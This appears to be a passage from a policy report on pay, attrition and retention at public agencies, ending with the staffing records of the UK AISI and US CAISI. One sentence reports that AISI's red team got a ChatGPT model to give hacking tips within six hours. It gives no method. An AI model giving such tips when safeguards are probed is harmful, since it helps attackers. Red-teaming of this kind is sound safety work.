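The history of one agency can't fully separate the effect of a raise from that of a slump in finance. *Escaping Pay for Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) had a better chance because it followed about 30,000 employees at several US financial regulators. Nine agencies, including the SEC, introduced performance pay at different times between 1981 and 2006, and the study compared agencies that had just introduced it with others that had not yet done so. A slump in finance would affect both groups, so it couldn't easily explain a difference between them.

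The reforms replaced mostly automatic raises with merit raises and widened the pay range for each job, partly to retain talented staff. *Escaping Pay for Performance* reports that regulators worked harder, but voluntary departures rose by 43% to 57%, and high-ability staff left for better opportunities in the private sector. With that increase, an agency that had been losing seven in 100 staff a year would lose ten or eleven.

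This looks inconsistent with Wisconsin, where flexible pay helped districts attract and keep effective teachers. The results may differ because teachers and bank examiners had different outside options. A good teacher's main alternative was another school district, so a raise of a few thousand dollars could persuade her to move or stay. A good bank examiner could perhaps double her pay in the private sector, which no merit raise within the agency's budget would match. Working harder may also have given her better experience to show a private employer, and a high performance rating may have helped prove her ability.

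Agencies didn't adopt performance pay at random, which weakens the conclusion. An agency might have adopted it because it expected to lose staff, and departures would have risen anyway. The agencies also oversee different parts of finance, so a boom in securities might have drawn staff away from the SEC without affecting bank examiners.

Performance pay at an AI evaluation body could likewise lead the best staff to do more work while they are there but leave sooner. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long new evaluators take to become useful and on how the movement of staff between government and industry affects oversight.

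### The prospect of promotion at the SEC

The prospect of higher pay later can also change how hard people work. *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz, 2019) matched the salaries and ranks of every SEC enforcement attorney between 2002 and 2017 to the cases they worked on. An attorney has a strong incentive if promotion would bring a large raise and she has a good chance of being promoted. Economists call this kind of competition among colleagues for a limited number of better-paid posts a tournament.

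*Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, a paper from LeBow College of Business, found that attorneys with stronger promotion incentives took part in more enforcement cases, especially those against severe misconduct. They also obtained tougher settlements, which more often included penalties and industry bans. These results are evidence against the idea that people competing for promotion will just take on as many easy cases as they can.

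Ambitious attorneys might both work harder and win promotion sooner, so enforcement would be correlated with incentives even if the prospect of a raise had no effect. Kalmenovitz therefore compared attorneys within the same office and rank. He also used salary differences that arose when the SEC moved to its new pay system, since individual attorneys hadn't chosen those differences.

It is less certain that the SEC as a whole enforced the law more vigorously, because incentives also affected which attorneys worked on which cases. If an ambitious attorney took a serious fraud case that a colleague would otherwise have handled, her record improved, but the SEC may have caught no more fraud. Total enforcement would rise only if staff found more misconduct or worked their cases harder.

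AISI's pay scale offers little incentive of this kind to senior staff. A researcher at the top of Level 6 earns £135,000 and would get £145,000 at Level 7, a raise of 7.4%. Researchers at Level 7 have no higher technical salary to work towards, and neither do CAISI evaluators at the federal pay ceiling.

### Much smaller gaps than in AI

Pay affected the quality of public work in ways that a count of filled posts would not show, even though the pay gaps were much narrower than those at AI evaluation bodies. The table shows the raise needed to close each gap.

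| Public pay compared with outside pay | Pay gap | Raise needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal workers with doctorates or professional degrees, wages only | 29% | 40% |
| Financial regulators, salary and bonus | Just over 50% | Just over 100% |
| CAISI's top salary and METR's top salary | 61% | 155% |
| CAISI's top salary and Anthropic's average package | 85% | 550% |

Financial regulators are the closest comparison, and their experience is mildly encouraging for a body that competes with METR for staff. The SEC kept operating even though its staff could earn about twice as much elsewhere, but it had trouble keeping them in good times. Nobody has tested whether a regulator can keep its best technical staff when companies pay six times as much.

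A 16% raise, like the one teachers got by moving to Appleton, would take CAISI's top salary to about $229,000, still 55% below METR's top salary and 82% below Anthropic's average package. Doubling CAISI's current top salary to $394,000 would cut the gap with METR to 22%, which is smaller than the average pay gap that federal workers with doctorates already accept. The gap with Anthropic's average package would still be 69%.

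## Who leaves public technical jobs, and why

Agencies that employ hackers, cryptographers and software engineers have kept staff despite pay gaps of around half. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has lost fewer than one in ten of its hackers in a year, even though some staff could double their salaries elsewhere. But a low attrition rate (the share of staff who leave in a year) is easy to misread as good evidence that staff stay for the mission, and people who care about a mission may leave when it changes.

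### How to read an attrition rate

Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reports that 37,945 people left the UK civil service in 2025–26. That was 6.9% of the workforce, the lowest rate in five years. Resignations accounted for 45% of the departures, retirements for 29% and dismissals for 9%. Only the 3.1% resignation rate gives much idea of how many people preferred another job, although some people retire because of pay, as teachers did in Wisconsin.

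Another 2,690 people, up from 615 a year earlier, left through voluntary exit schemes, which pay staff to leave. These departures are hard to classify because someone who takes the money may have a better job lined up or may expect to lose her post anyway.

Turnover figures can also leave out people who change jobs within a department. Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls* reports that the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that this omission significantly understates turnover. If an AISI researcher moved to a policy team in the same department, AISI would lose an evaluator but the department's turnover figure would stay the same. Jeon and Robertson's study of US federal employees, *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, makes a related distinction between those who plan to resign and those who plan to retire or move to another agency.

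An overall attrition rate can hide the most damaging losses. If a body with 250 staff loses five of its ten best evaluators and ten other people in a year, its attrition rate is 6%, which is below the UK civil service average. The rate for the ten evaluators alone is 50%, but each departure from a group that small changes its rate by ten percentage points, so one bad year is weak evidence of a lasting problem.

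*Government workforce planning* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, says public bodies can track length in post and reasons for leaving as well as total turnover. But it finds that departments typically have poor information about their staff's skills, so many of them would struggle to tell whether they were losing the people they most needed.

Low attrition can also be a problem. Nextgov's *Who's Worried About the 96 Percent Retention Rate at NSA?* (2016) reports that the NSA kept 96.7% of its staff in 2015, and that its director, Mike Rogers, worried this was too many. Rogers said it would take 30 years to renew the workforce at that pace, while companies hired the new talent. AI methods change much faster than that, so an evaluation body with no turnover could soon fall behind.

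### Does motivation keep people in their jobs?

Perry's 2011 review found that people with high public service motivation were more inclined to stay in government. Later reviews are less clear. Awan, Bel and Esteve pooled studies of five supposed benefits of this motivation, including job satisfaction and individual performance, and found a real effect on all except intention to leave.

Guan, Homberg and colleagues looked only at the intention to leave, combining 52 samples covering 80,486 people. They found that motivation affected this intention more through fit, meaning how well a person and her organisation suit each other, than through commitment to the organisation. This could explain why Awan and colleagues found no overall effect. Motivated people may be especially likely to stay where the work serves their values and to leave where it doesn't, and these effects would partly cancel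 out across many organisations.

Intending to leave is also different from leaving. Someone who wants to go may never get an offer, and someone who is content may leave when a company recruits them. Bednarczuk notes in *Public Service Motivation and Attrition* that few studies have examined actual departures, so it is uncertain whether the link between motivation and plans to leave also holds for exits.

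Deserranno's experiment in Uganda, which recorded who quit, suggests that mission can substitute for salary in keeping staff, because the less prosocial recruits seemed more likely to leave. But none of the women in the experiment was turning down a job at an AI company, so the result may not apply to staff at government AI evaluation bodies.

Better pay and promotion prospects only slightly reduced public employees' stated desire to leave, and the working environment mattered more, according to Hur and Abner's *What makes public employees want to leave their job?* (2024), which combined the results of earlier studies. The 59 studies covered teachers and social workers as well as IT professionals, according to Route Fifty's *What Keeps Public Employees In Their Jobs?* (2023).

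That result probably doesn't carry over to AI researchers. If everyone in a survey could earn 10% more elsewhere, pay can't explain why some of them want to leave and others don't. It could still be decisive if outside pay doubled. A survey of current employees also misses everyone who has already left for more money.

### Hackers at the NSA

The NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications, competes with companies for mathematicians and hackers. In January 2018 its attrition rate was 5.6% among science, technology and mathematics staff, according to The Virginia Gazette (2018). Among hackers and the staff of its round-the-clock centre for monitoring cyberattacks, the rate was 8% or 9%, which was still low by the technology industry's standards.

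John Yelnosky, who worked in the NSA's human resources department, said that departing employees wrote in their exit interviews, "I'm leaving to double my salary", according to Defense One's *The NSA's Fight To Keep Its Best Hackers* (2015). An employee who can double her salary by leaving earns 50% less than she could elsewhere, which is close to the pay gap at US financial regulators. The SEC, one of those regulators, lost 15% of its attorneys, accountants and examiners in 2000.

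The NSA may have kept more of its specialists because it offers work that is illegal almost anywhere else, such as breaking into foreign computer networks. AISI's access to unreleased models is a weaker advantage, because a researcher at an AI company can work on at least one such model and also get equity. The SEC is also a slightly unfair comparison, because the boom and better-paying regulators were drawing its staff away.

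The NSA's figures don't show whether it lost its best hackers or its average ones. Ellison Anne Williams, who left the NSA in 2016 to start a data-security company, told The Virginia Gazette that the agency was losing much of its strongest technical talent. More than ten of her own employees had come from the NSA. She could judge their ability better than most outsiders, but she had only seen the people who left.

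The Star's *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017) reported that the agency's overall attrition rate had risen steadily since 2009 to just under 6% of about 36,000 employees. Current and former officials gave reasons beyond pay, blaming a disruptive reorganisation and the new president's hostile relationship with the intelligence agencies. In 2016 a former official told CyberScoop that some colleagues had in effect retired without leaving, which demotivated those who were still working hard.

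### Special pay at the Department of Homeland Security

To compete for specialists, the US Department of Homeland Security spent seven years building its Cyber Talent Management System, which was meant to hire people faster and can pay them more than the usual federal ceiling. The department hoped to make 150 job offers in the first fiscal year but hired only 21 people, and had hired about 80 by April 2023, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023).

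ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* reports that 94% of recruits remained after two years, which would mean losing about 3% a year. But few people had joined early enough to be counted, so a handful of departures would have changed the result. About half of the recruits were in entry-level jobs, where the pay gap is usually smaller.

The department had created a retention payment for existing staff in 2015. It added 10% to 25% to the salaries of employees at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defence agency, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An analyst who earned $150,000 and could earn $300,000 elsewhere would have received up to $37,500, which would have narrowed her pay gap from 50% to as little as 37.5%.

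The payments were meant for a small group with rare skills, but by December 2025 the programme covered nearly half of the agency's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). The department's inspector general found that people without critical cybersecurity skills had received $21,000 to $25,000 a year (Smalley, *DHS inspector general*).

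The cyber agency spent more than $138 million on these incentives between 2020 and 2024, but its personnel office kept no records of who received how much. So nobody can compare the resignations of people who got the money with those of similar people who didn't, or tell whether the payments kept hundreds of specialists in government or almost none.

In January 2025 GAO reported that five other departments also had difficulty keeping cybersecurity staff, and that none had evaluated whether its remedies worked. According to GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026), most civilian agencies lacked good information even on the size and cost of their cybersecurity workforce. The government had built an online dashboard to combine the data, but five of the six agencies GAO examined didn't use it.

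After the audit, the cyber agency decided to end the retention payments by September 30, 2026 and rely on the special pay system instead. Existing employees had no direct way to transfer to it and would have had to compete for their own jobs unless the department changed the rules. More than 70% of the staff in the agency's cybersecurity division received the payments, according to a person who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive, so a badly managed change could mean a pay cut for most of its specialists.

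### Digital staff in the UK government

Low attrition among digital staff in the British civil service may partly reflect weak management. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) puts their average attrition at 6% to 15%, including some who moved to other public bodies. It suggests that poor performers stay because managers rarely act on their performance. The best staff get little extra reward and may leave the public sector.

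According to the review, a sense of mission attracts digital specialists but is "not sufficient to retain top talent". One senior leader complained of constantly losing highly talented people to companies with better pay and more flexible working. Leaders tend to remember the departures that hurt most, though, so comparing the performance ratings of those who left and those who stayed would provide stronger evidence.

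The table compares three groups of public specialists. The last column assumes that each group keeps losing staff at the same rate.

| Staff | Pay gap | Attrition rate | Share still there after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA hackers and monitoring staff, 2018 | 50% for those who could double their pay | 8–9% | 62–66% |
| SEC attorneys, accountants and examiners, 2000 | About 50% | 15% | 44% |
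| UK civil service digital staff, 2025 review | 9–37%, depending on the role | 6–15% | 44–73% |

Attrition is not consistently higher where the pay gap is wider. This could be due to differences in the work and the job market, or to errors in measuring the gap. The review found that technical architects, who design computer systems, earned £30,000 less than their private-sector counterparts. Another report published the same week put the difference at £17,000, according to Civil Service World's *Uncompetitive tech salaries hindering recruitment, retention*.

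The UK government may have more trouble filling digital jobs than keeping people in them. Half of its digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, compared with 22% in 2019. A team that lost 10% of its staff each year and replaced only half of those who left would shrink by more than a fifth in five years, although its attrition rate would look unremarkable.

Contractors cover some unfilled jobs, at about three times the annual cost of a permanent employee. In 2023–24, one in three government cybersecurity jobs was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, according to Computer Weekly. Temporary workers made up 70% of specialist security architects. A department that replaces its experts with contractors can keep its systems running, but it loses knowledge when each contract ends and has to pay to replace it.

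The digital share of the civil service has grown more recently, from 4.9% in April 2025 to 5.2% that October, according to *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. A broader definition raised the October figure to 5.7%. The government wants 10% by 2030, but at that pace it would not get there until late 2032. The share also rises when other civil servants leave, so it can't show whether the government has become better at keeping its digital specialists.

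### When the mission changes

If motivation keeps people in their jobs mainly through fit, a new government can make that same motivation a reason to leave. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) examines departures around elections using federal career records from 1988 to 2011. It finds that the civil service was largely stable, but that some pockets of employees were more likely to leave, particularly among senior officials.

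Bolton and colleagues argue that elections can change an agency's policies and reduce civil servants' influence over its decisions. Senior officials have the most influence to lose, and many find it easier to leave because they have good outside offers or are old enough to retire. Staff at a small AI evaluation body may be more like these senior officials than like other civil servants, because a minister can redirect nearly all of the body's work at once.

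Most people who disagree with a new government stay, and their work may suffer. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, compared government contracts overseen by the same US procurement officers under presidents whose politics did and didn't match the officers'. When the politics didn't match, cost overruns were 8% higher than average.

The mismatched officers didn't choose different contractors or types of contract, and surveys of federal employees also pointed to lower morale, as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts after a change of mission. But party politics is only a rough measure of mission. An officer can vote for a president and still dislike what he does to her agency, so the study may understate the effect of losing faith in the work itself.

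Spenkuch and colleagues found that civil service departures hardly rose or fell when the presidency changed hands, so attrition figures would not have shown the problem. Cost overruns appear in the accounts, but a dangerous capability that a discouraged AI evaluator missed would not.

### The departures of 2025

Political change can also remove people who want to stay. More than a third of the US cyber defence agency's workforce left through layoffs, buyouts or early retirement in 2025, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). That is about four times the rate at which the NSA was losing hackers in 2018. Few of those who left the cyber defence agency had resigned for better pay, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have given up higher salaries to stay.

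Staff with special pay were among the easiest to dismiss. Everyone hired through the Cyber Talent Management System served three years on probation, and nearly all were still in that period when the mass firings began, a former personnel employee told CBS News (*Cybersecurity agency's top recruits decimated by DOGE cuts*). In February 2025 the agency fired 130 probationary workers, more than 4% of its staff. It had 142 people on special pay but did not disclose how many of them it fired.

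Some of the 130 had given up seven-figure salaries to join the government, which later dismissed them. Their choice to join showed that mission can outweigh a very large pay gap, at least for a few people. Paula Davis, who waited 13 months between her job offer and her first day, called the work her "dream job". Kelly Shaw, one of the first recruits on special pay, said she would have to go back if asked, but that the agency would need to earn back her trust.

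A candidate may want extra pay for the risk of dismissal. A one-in-five chance of losing a $200,000 job and spending six months out of work would mean an expected loss of $20,000 in salary. That is small compared with the pay gap for a senior AI researcher. But she would also lose the work for which she had accepted lower pay, and another employer might by then have filled the job she turned down.

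The departures included experienced leaders as well as new recruits. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reports that Mark Montgomery, who directed a cybersecurity policy group, said people had left at random and CISA had lost a disproportionate number of senior executives. CyberScoop lists leaders of work on ransomware, threat hunting and secure software among those who left. The specialists who remained had lost some of the people who could train them or protect their projects.

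### How pay compares with other reasons

Slow hiring makes every departure more disruptive. If a team of 20 loses two people a year and each replacement takes 13 months, about two posts will be empty at any time. The remaining staff have to cover the work, which the National Audit Office warns can cause burnout and more resignations. An agency may also wait a year for a recruit whose new security clearance then makes it easier for other employers to hire her away.

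Poor career prospects are another common complaint. In the State of Digital Government Review, about 45% of civil service respondents thought progression was poorly defined. But Glassdoor ratings by current and former employees suggest that pay was the bigger complaint for some groups. Civil service data specialists rated their pay and benefits 20% below the private-sector benchmark, their career opportunities level with it and their work-life balance 5% above it. The ratings came from only 121 people who chose to post reviews.

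Specialists may care more about having influence than about formal promotion. Only four central government departments in the UK had a digital leader on their executive committee, and digital staff said policy teams treated them as people to manage instead of colleagues who could help find solutions. An engineer who accepts lower pay to shape policy has little reason to stay if nobody consults her. Outdated technology, which made up an estimated 28% of central government systems in 2024, probably adds to the frustration.

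Pay is likely to matter most for the specialists with the best outside offers, while management and working conditions matter more for everyone else. That would reconcile the small effect of pay in Hur and Abner's analysis with the NSA's exit interviews. If so, an evaluation body could reduce its average attrition by improving promotion and management and still lose its best evaluators to companies. Those improvements are worth making because most cost far less than matching company pay, but they are unlikely to make up for a pay gap of several hundred thousand dollars.

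### What exit surveys cannot show

Exit surveys record the reasons employees are willing to give. Someone who will need a reference may cite her new salary rather than her manager's incompetence. Even an honest answer can mislead. An engineer who leaves to double her salary could probably have done so a year earlier, so although the salary helps explain which job she took, something else may have prompted her to start looking.

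Exit surveys also lack a comparison with people who stay. If 70% of leavers complained about pay, but so did 70% of their remaining colleagues, the complaint would not distinguish the two groups. These surveys cannot show how many capable people never applied because of the salary, or whether a raise would have changed anyone's decision.

Researchers have studied hiring technical staff more than keeping them, as *Expectations vs. reality* (2025), a study of digital teams in US state and local government, points out. The US cyber defence agency could have learned a good deal from its retention payments if it had introduced them at different times for similar teams and recorded who resigned. Wisconsin's school districts provided this kind of comparison by accident.

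The top civil servant at the department that houses AISI told Parliament in a letter that the UK government plans to reform digital pay and track retention in priority digital and AI jobs (Mian, 2026). Retention rates alone would not show which specialists had left. If the government also recorded leavers' performance ratings and new salaries, it could find out whether it was losing its best people and how much more they were earning elsewhere.

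## The staffing record of the AI evaluation bodies

AISI and CAISI advertise almost the same top salary for technical staff, but their staffing records are very different. AISI has built a technical staff of more than 100 since 2023. CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026 and still had no permanent replacement that November. The two bodies also differ in budget, political support and freedom to publish, so it is hard to tell how much mission contributed to either record.

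### AISI's growth

The Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into the AI Security Institute (AISI), had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By August 2025 AISI had about 90 technical staff. In mid-2026 the institute put the number at more than 100.

Figures for the whole organisation are harder to compare. In February 2024 a minister gave a total of roughly 200 officials, but that included the government's AI Policy Directorate (Bhatti, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). The New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) mentions roughly 100 employees, far fewer than the figure of 250 from the previous August. The lower figure probably covers only technical staff, because *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) describes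 AISI as having grown from dozens to hundreds of staff over two years.

Technical headcount therefore rose more than sixfold in about two years and then much more slowly. AISI may have reached the size it wanted, or departures may have nearly matched arrivals. Headcounts alone are not enough to tell which. If AISI went from 90 technical staff to 105 in a year, it could have hired 20 people and lost five, an attrition rate of about 6%, or hired 50 and lost 35, a rate of 39%.

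The two parliamentary answers give the number of people in post but not the number who left. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's 2025–26 accounts (DSIT, 2026) end in March 2026, before that summer's departures. Without a count of technical leavers, nobody outside AISI can tell whether it keeps its specialists or is just good at replacing them.

Vacancy listings are no clearer. In late November 2026, the AI Security Institute's careers page listed no open technical roles. That could mean every post was full or hiring had paused. The page may also have been out of date, since it still placed the institute in a department that the government had decided in July to disband.

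### What recruits gave up

Many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, according to The Star. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. He leads its red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. His team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips, so at least some of AISI's recruits can do the work well.

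Someone who turns down $2 million a year for AISI's top salary gives up about 90% of her pay. Sacrifices this large are rarer in the studies of ordinary workers. If engineers would give up 10% on average, with the spread that Hu and Hirsh measured, only about two people in a pool of 5,000 would accept such a cut, but AISI seems to have found more than two.

The evidence is limited because nobody has published how many people turned down these packages or how many took them. A multimillion-dollar package may also cover several years, which would make the annual pay cut smaller. Some of AISI's staff came from universities and intelligence agencies, and for them AISI's pay may have been a raise.

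Some staff called their time at AISI a "tour of duty", meaning a public job that someone takes, usually for one to four years, before returning to private work. The pay cut looks less extreme over a whole career. Two years at 90% below market pay would cost 4.5% of a 40-year career's earnings, if pay were otherwise constant, which is slightly below the range of discounts that researchers have measured in ordinary jobs.

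The calculation leaves out any shares that would have risen sharply in value during those two years, and any increase in later pay from government experience. Still, many more engineers might accept a large pay cut for two years than for a whole career.

The drawback is constant recruitment. If AISI had 100 evaluators who each stayed two years, it would have to replace 50 every year, and it would soon run short of enthusiasts unless earlier recruits returned for another tour.

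Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and became its chair, gave up equity rather than a salary. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. The Star puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and says it could soon reach $900 billion. If Hogarth sold at the lower valuation, every $100,000 of his shares would be worth $22.5 million at the higher one, before dilution from later share issues.

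Hogarth said that he had a mortgage and that the decision was "expensive". But he could not have known how expensive it would become, so the eventual loss overstates what he knowingly gave up for the mission. An Anthropic employee facing the same choice in 2026 would have a much better idea of the cost, and her larger fortune might make it easier to bear.

### What AISI offers besides pay

Influence was part of what attracted Geoffrey Irving to AISI, which he joined from Google DeepMind as a research director before becoming its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that in his first few days the government asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of international promises on AI safety. He calls AISI his favourite job so far and says it gives researchers unusually direct access to senior decision-makers.

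Irving had expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice, but he found far more room for research outside the companies than he had assumed. This suggests that other company researchers may also underestimate how much research they could do in government. If so, AISI could attract some of them by describing the job better, as the police postcards did. Irving was recruiting for AISI when he wrote this, though, so he had reason to emphasise its strengths.

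Access to models helps too. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement. It also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. A university could offer a researcher similar independence, but probably not both the model access and the computing resources.

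AISI researchers' access does not include information about how companies train the leading models, according to The Star, although the institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches. Either way, a researcher who wants to study training from the inside would have a reason to prefer a company.

### Faster hiring and a new pay post

AISI has also tried to remove obstacles to hiring. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that AISI piloted "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring while keeping interview and oversight standards. He did not say how much time they saved.

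Wallich was less positive about the rest of the system. He said rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills. For example, a panel that can't see a candidate's name may not know that she wrote a well-known paper on the problem she would be hired to solve.

Security vetting can also limit what recruits from abroad are able to do. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but it says that standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residency, and the highest level at least ten. Not every role needs clearance, so an American could start testing models soon after arriving. But she might be unable to explain her findings in a classified meeting, which would limit the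 influence that made the job attractive.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised a post devoted to pay and retention, titled *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*. The work includes technical allowances, senior pay cases and "non-standard reward approaches", which AISI describes as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The postholder would also maintain the evidence leaders use to make pay decisions.

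AISI advertised a post for someone to manage pay, so its leaders evidently did not think that mission alone would keep their staff. The post paid £44,620, less than a third of the top technical salary, and its holder could only recommend changes. Larger pay rises might need approval from elsewhere in government. The advertisement is weak evidence of a retention crisis, because any organisation with hundreds of staff might want someone in this role.

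### Departures from AISI

UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of AISI's creators, left the civil service in August 2024 after advising the government on technology for two years. Most of AISI's senior leaders changed between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026.

| Person and role | Departure from the role | Next position | Stated reason |
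|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott, founding director | Autumn 2025 | Senior AI post in the parent department | Promotion |
| Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist | 2026 | New nonprofit in California | Family |
| Adam Beaumont, interim director | August 2026 | GCHQ, the UK signals intelligence agency | Return to an earlier post |
| Jade Leung, chief technology officer | End of September 2026 | AISI vice-chair and part-time Stanford fellow | Personal circumstances |
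| Brigit Goebelbecker, strategy principal | Autumn 2026 | Chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation | New job |

None of the five left for an AI company. Junior engineers who did might not have attracted press coverage, so the table can't show that company pay was unimportant. But it suggests that AISI's competitors for senior people include the rest of government and nonprofits with similar missions.

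Ilott's case also shows that an evaluation body can lose leaders to promotion. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Ilott became interim director general for AI at DSIT. The government kept his experience, but AISI had to find a new director. In August 2026, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* reported that he would lead the AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

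Leung had led OpenAI's governance team before joining AISI. In August 2025, before she stepped back, she also became the prime minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). AISI lost part of its chief technology officer's week, which a headcount would not have shown. She will continue to advise the government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

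AISI also kept some of its leaders. Henry de Zoete, the new director, had helped to establish it. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, had worked there or at its predecessor since 2023, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) presents both as additions. AISI lost senior researchers that year but had experienced officials ready to run it.

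### A nonprofit with a similar mission

AISI lost other researchers along with Irving. His nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, launched in June 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*) and works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, were also founders, and Resolution says that more researchers from the team joined them.

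Under the joining condition, even a modest raise could persuade a researcher to leave AISI for Resolution if she values Resolution's mission as highly as AISI's. Resolution says its pay is "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though it won't match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

Pay was one of several attractions. Irving wanted to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and Resolution says it aims to pursue a wide range of theoretical and experimental approaches within one organisation. Its founders chose not to join an AI company because they wanted to be free to speak out if their research showed that alignment was failing, and they feared that companies would draw them towards more urgent and conventional safety work.

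Government may find it hard to match the speed of private funding. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation, although $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is 16 times CAISI's annual budget. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing for the same people.

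AISI may still benefit from some of its former staff's work. Irving planned to keep advising it, and Resolution intends to publish openly by default. If Resolution solves a problem that AISI would otherwise have worked on, the public may lose little from the move. But AISI would have fewer people who could judge a company's alignment claims on the government's behalf.

### The move to a new department

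In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT and move AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). He asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum.

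The move could make AISI more attractive by bringing its researchers closer to the prime minister. It could also delay pay decisions while officials settle who is responsible for them. Irving, Beaumont and Leung left in the same few months as the move, so a later rise or fall in resignations would be hard to attribute to it.

A committee chair complained to de Zoete that a July request to meet AISI was not confirmed until September, and that AISI then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). This is a small sign of strain, but the change of government and director may explain the delay, and a scheduling problem is weak evidence about the technical teams.

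### CAISI's small budget

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AISI's annual budget of £66 million (about $89 million) is nearly nine times as large. The £360 million of government money that The Star mentions is about five and a half times AISI's annual budget, so comparing it directly with CAISI's $10 million would greatly exaggerate the difference.

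CAISI's entire budget would pay about 50 people at its own top salary, or about 20 at METR's, with nothing left for computing, benefits or travel. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's daily staff costs were nearly twice CAISI's annual budget. Even if hundreds of engineers were willing to work at CAISI for its current pay, it could not afford to hire them all.

Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that it was hard to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for tours of duty and said that this "does require resources", linking mission-based recruitment to money. A researcher who accepts low pay for two years will probably still expect enough computing power to do the work.

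Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill to make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because it was too early to know exactly how much it would need. Permanent legal status might help recruitment as much as the money, because candidates would have less reason to fear that CAISI would disappear.

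### Two directors in three months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. He lost the job within days, and there are two accounts of why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports one of them, from a department official who said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department selected Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, while Burns was still completing the steps to join.

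The other account, from the Washington Post as summarised by MeriTalk, is that Burns was asked to resign and lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

Both accounts may be true, because the department did not explain why it changed its mind. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

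Either way, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies was willing to run CAISI, and the government turned him away, which low pay can't explain. If the Post's account is right, other Anthropic researchers, who are among the people best qualified to test frontier models, may doubt that CAISI would welcome them.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not named one by November 8, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

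### A changing mission and fewer public reports

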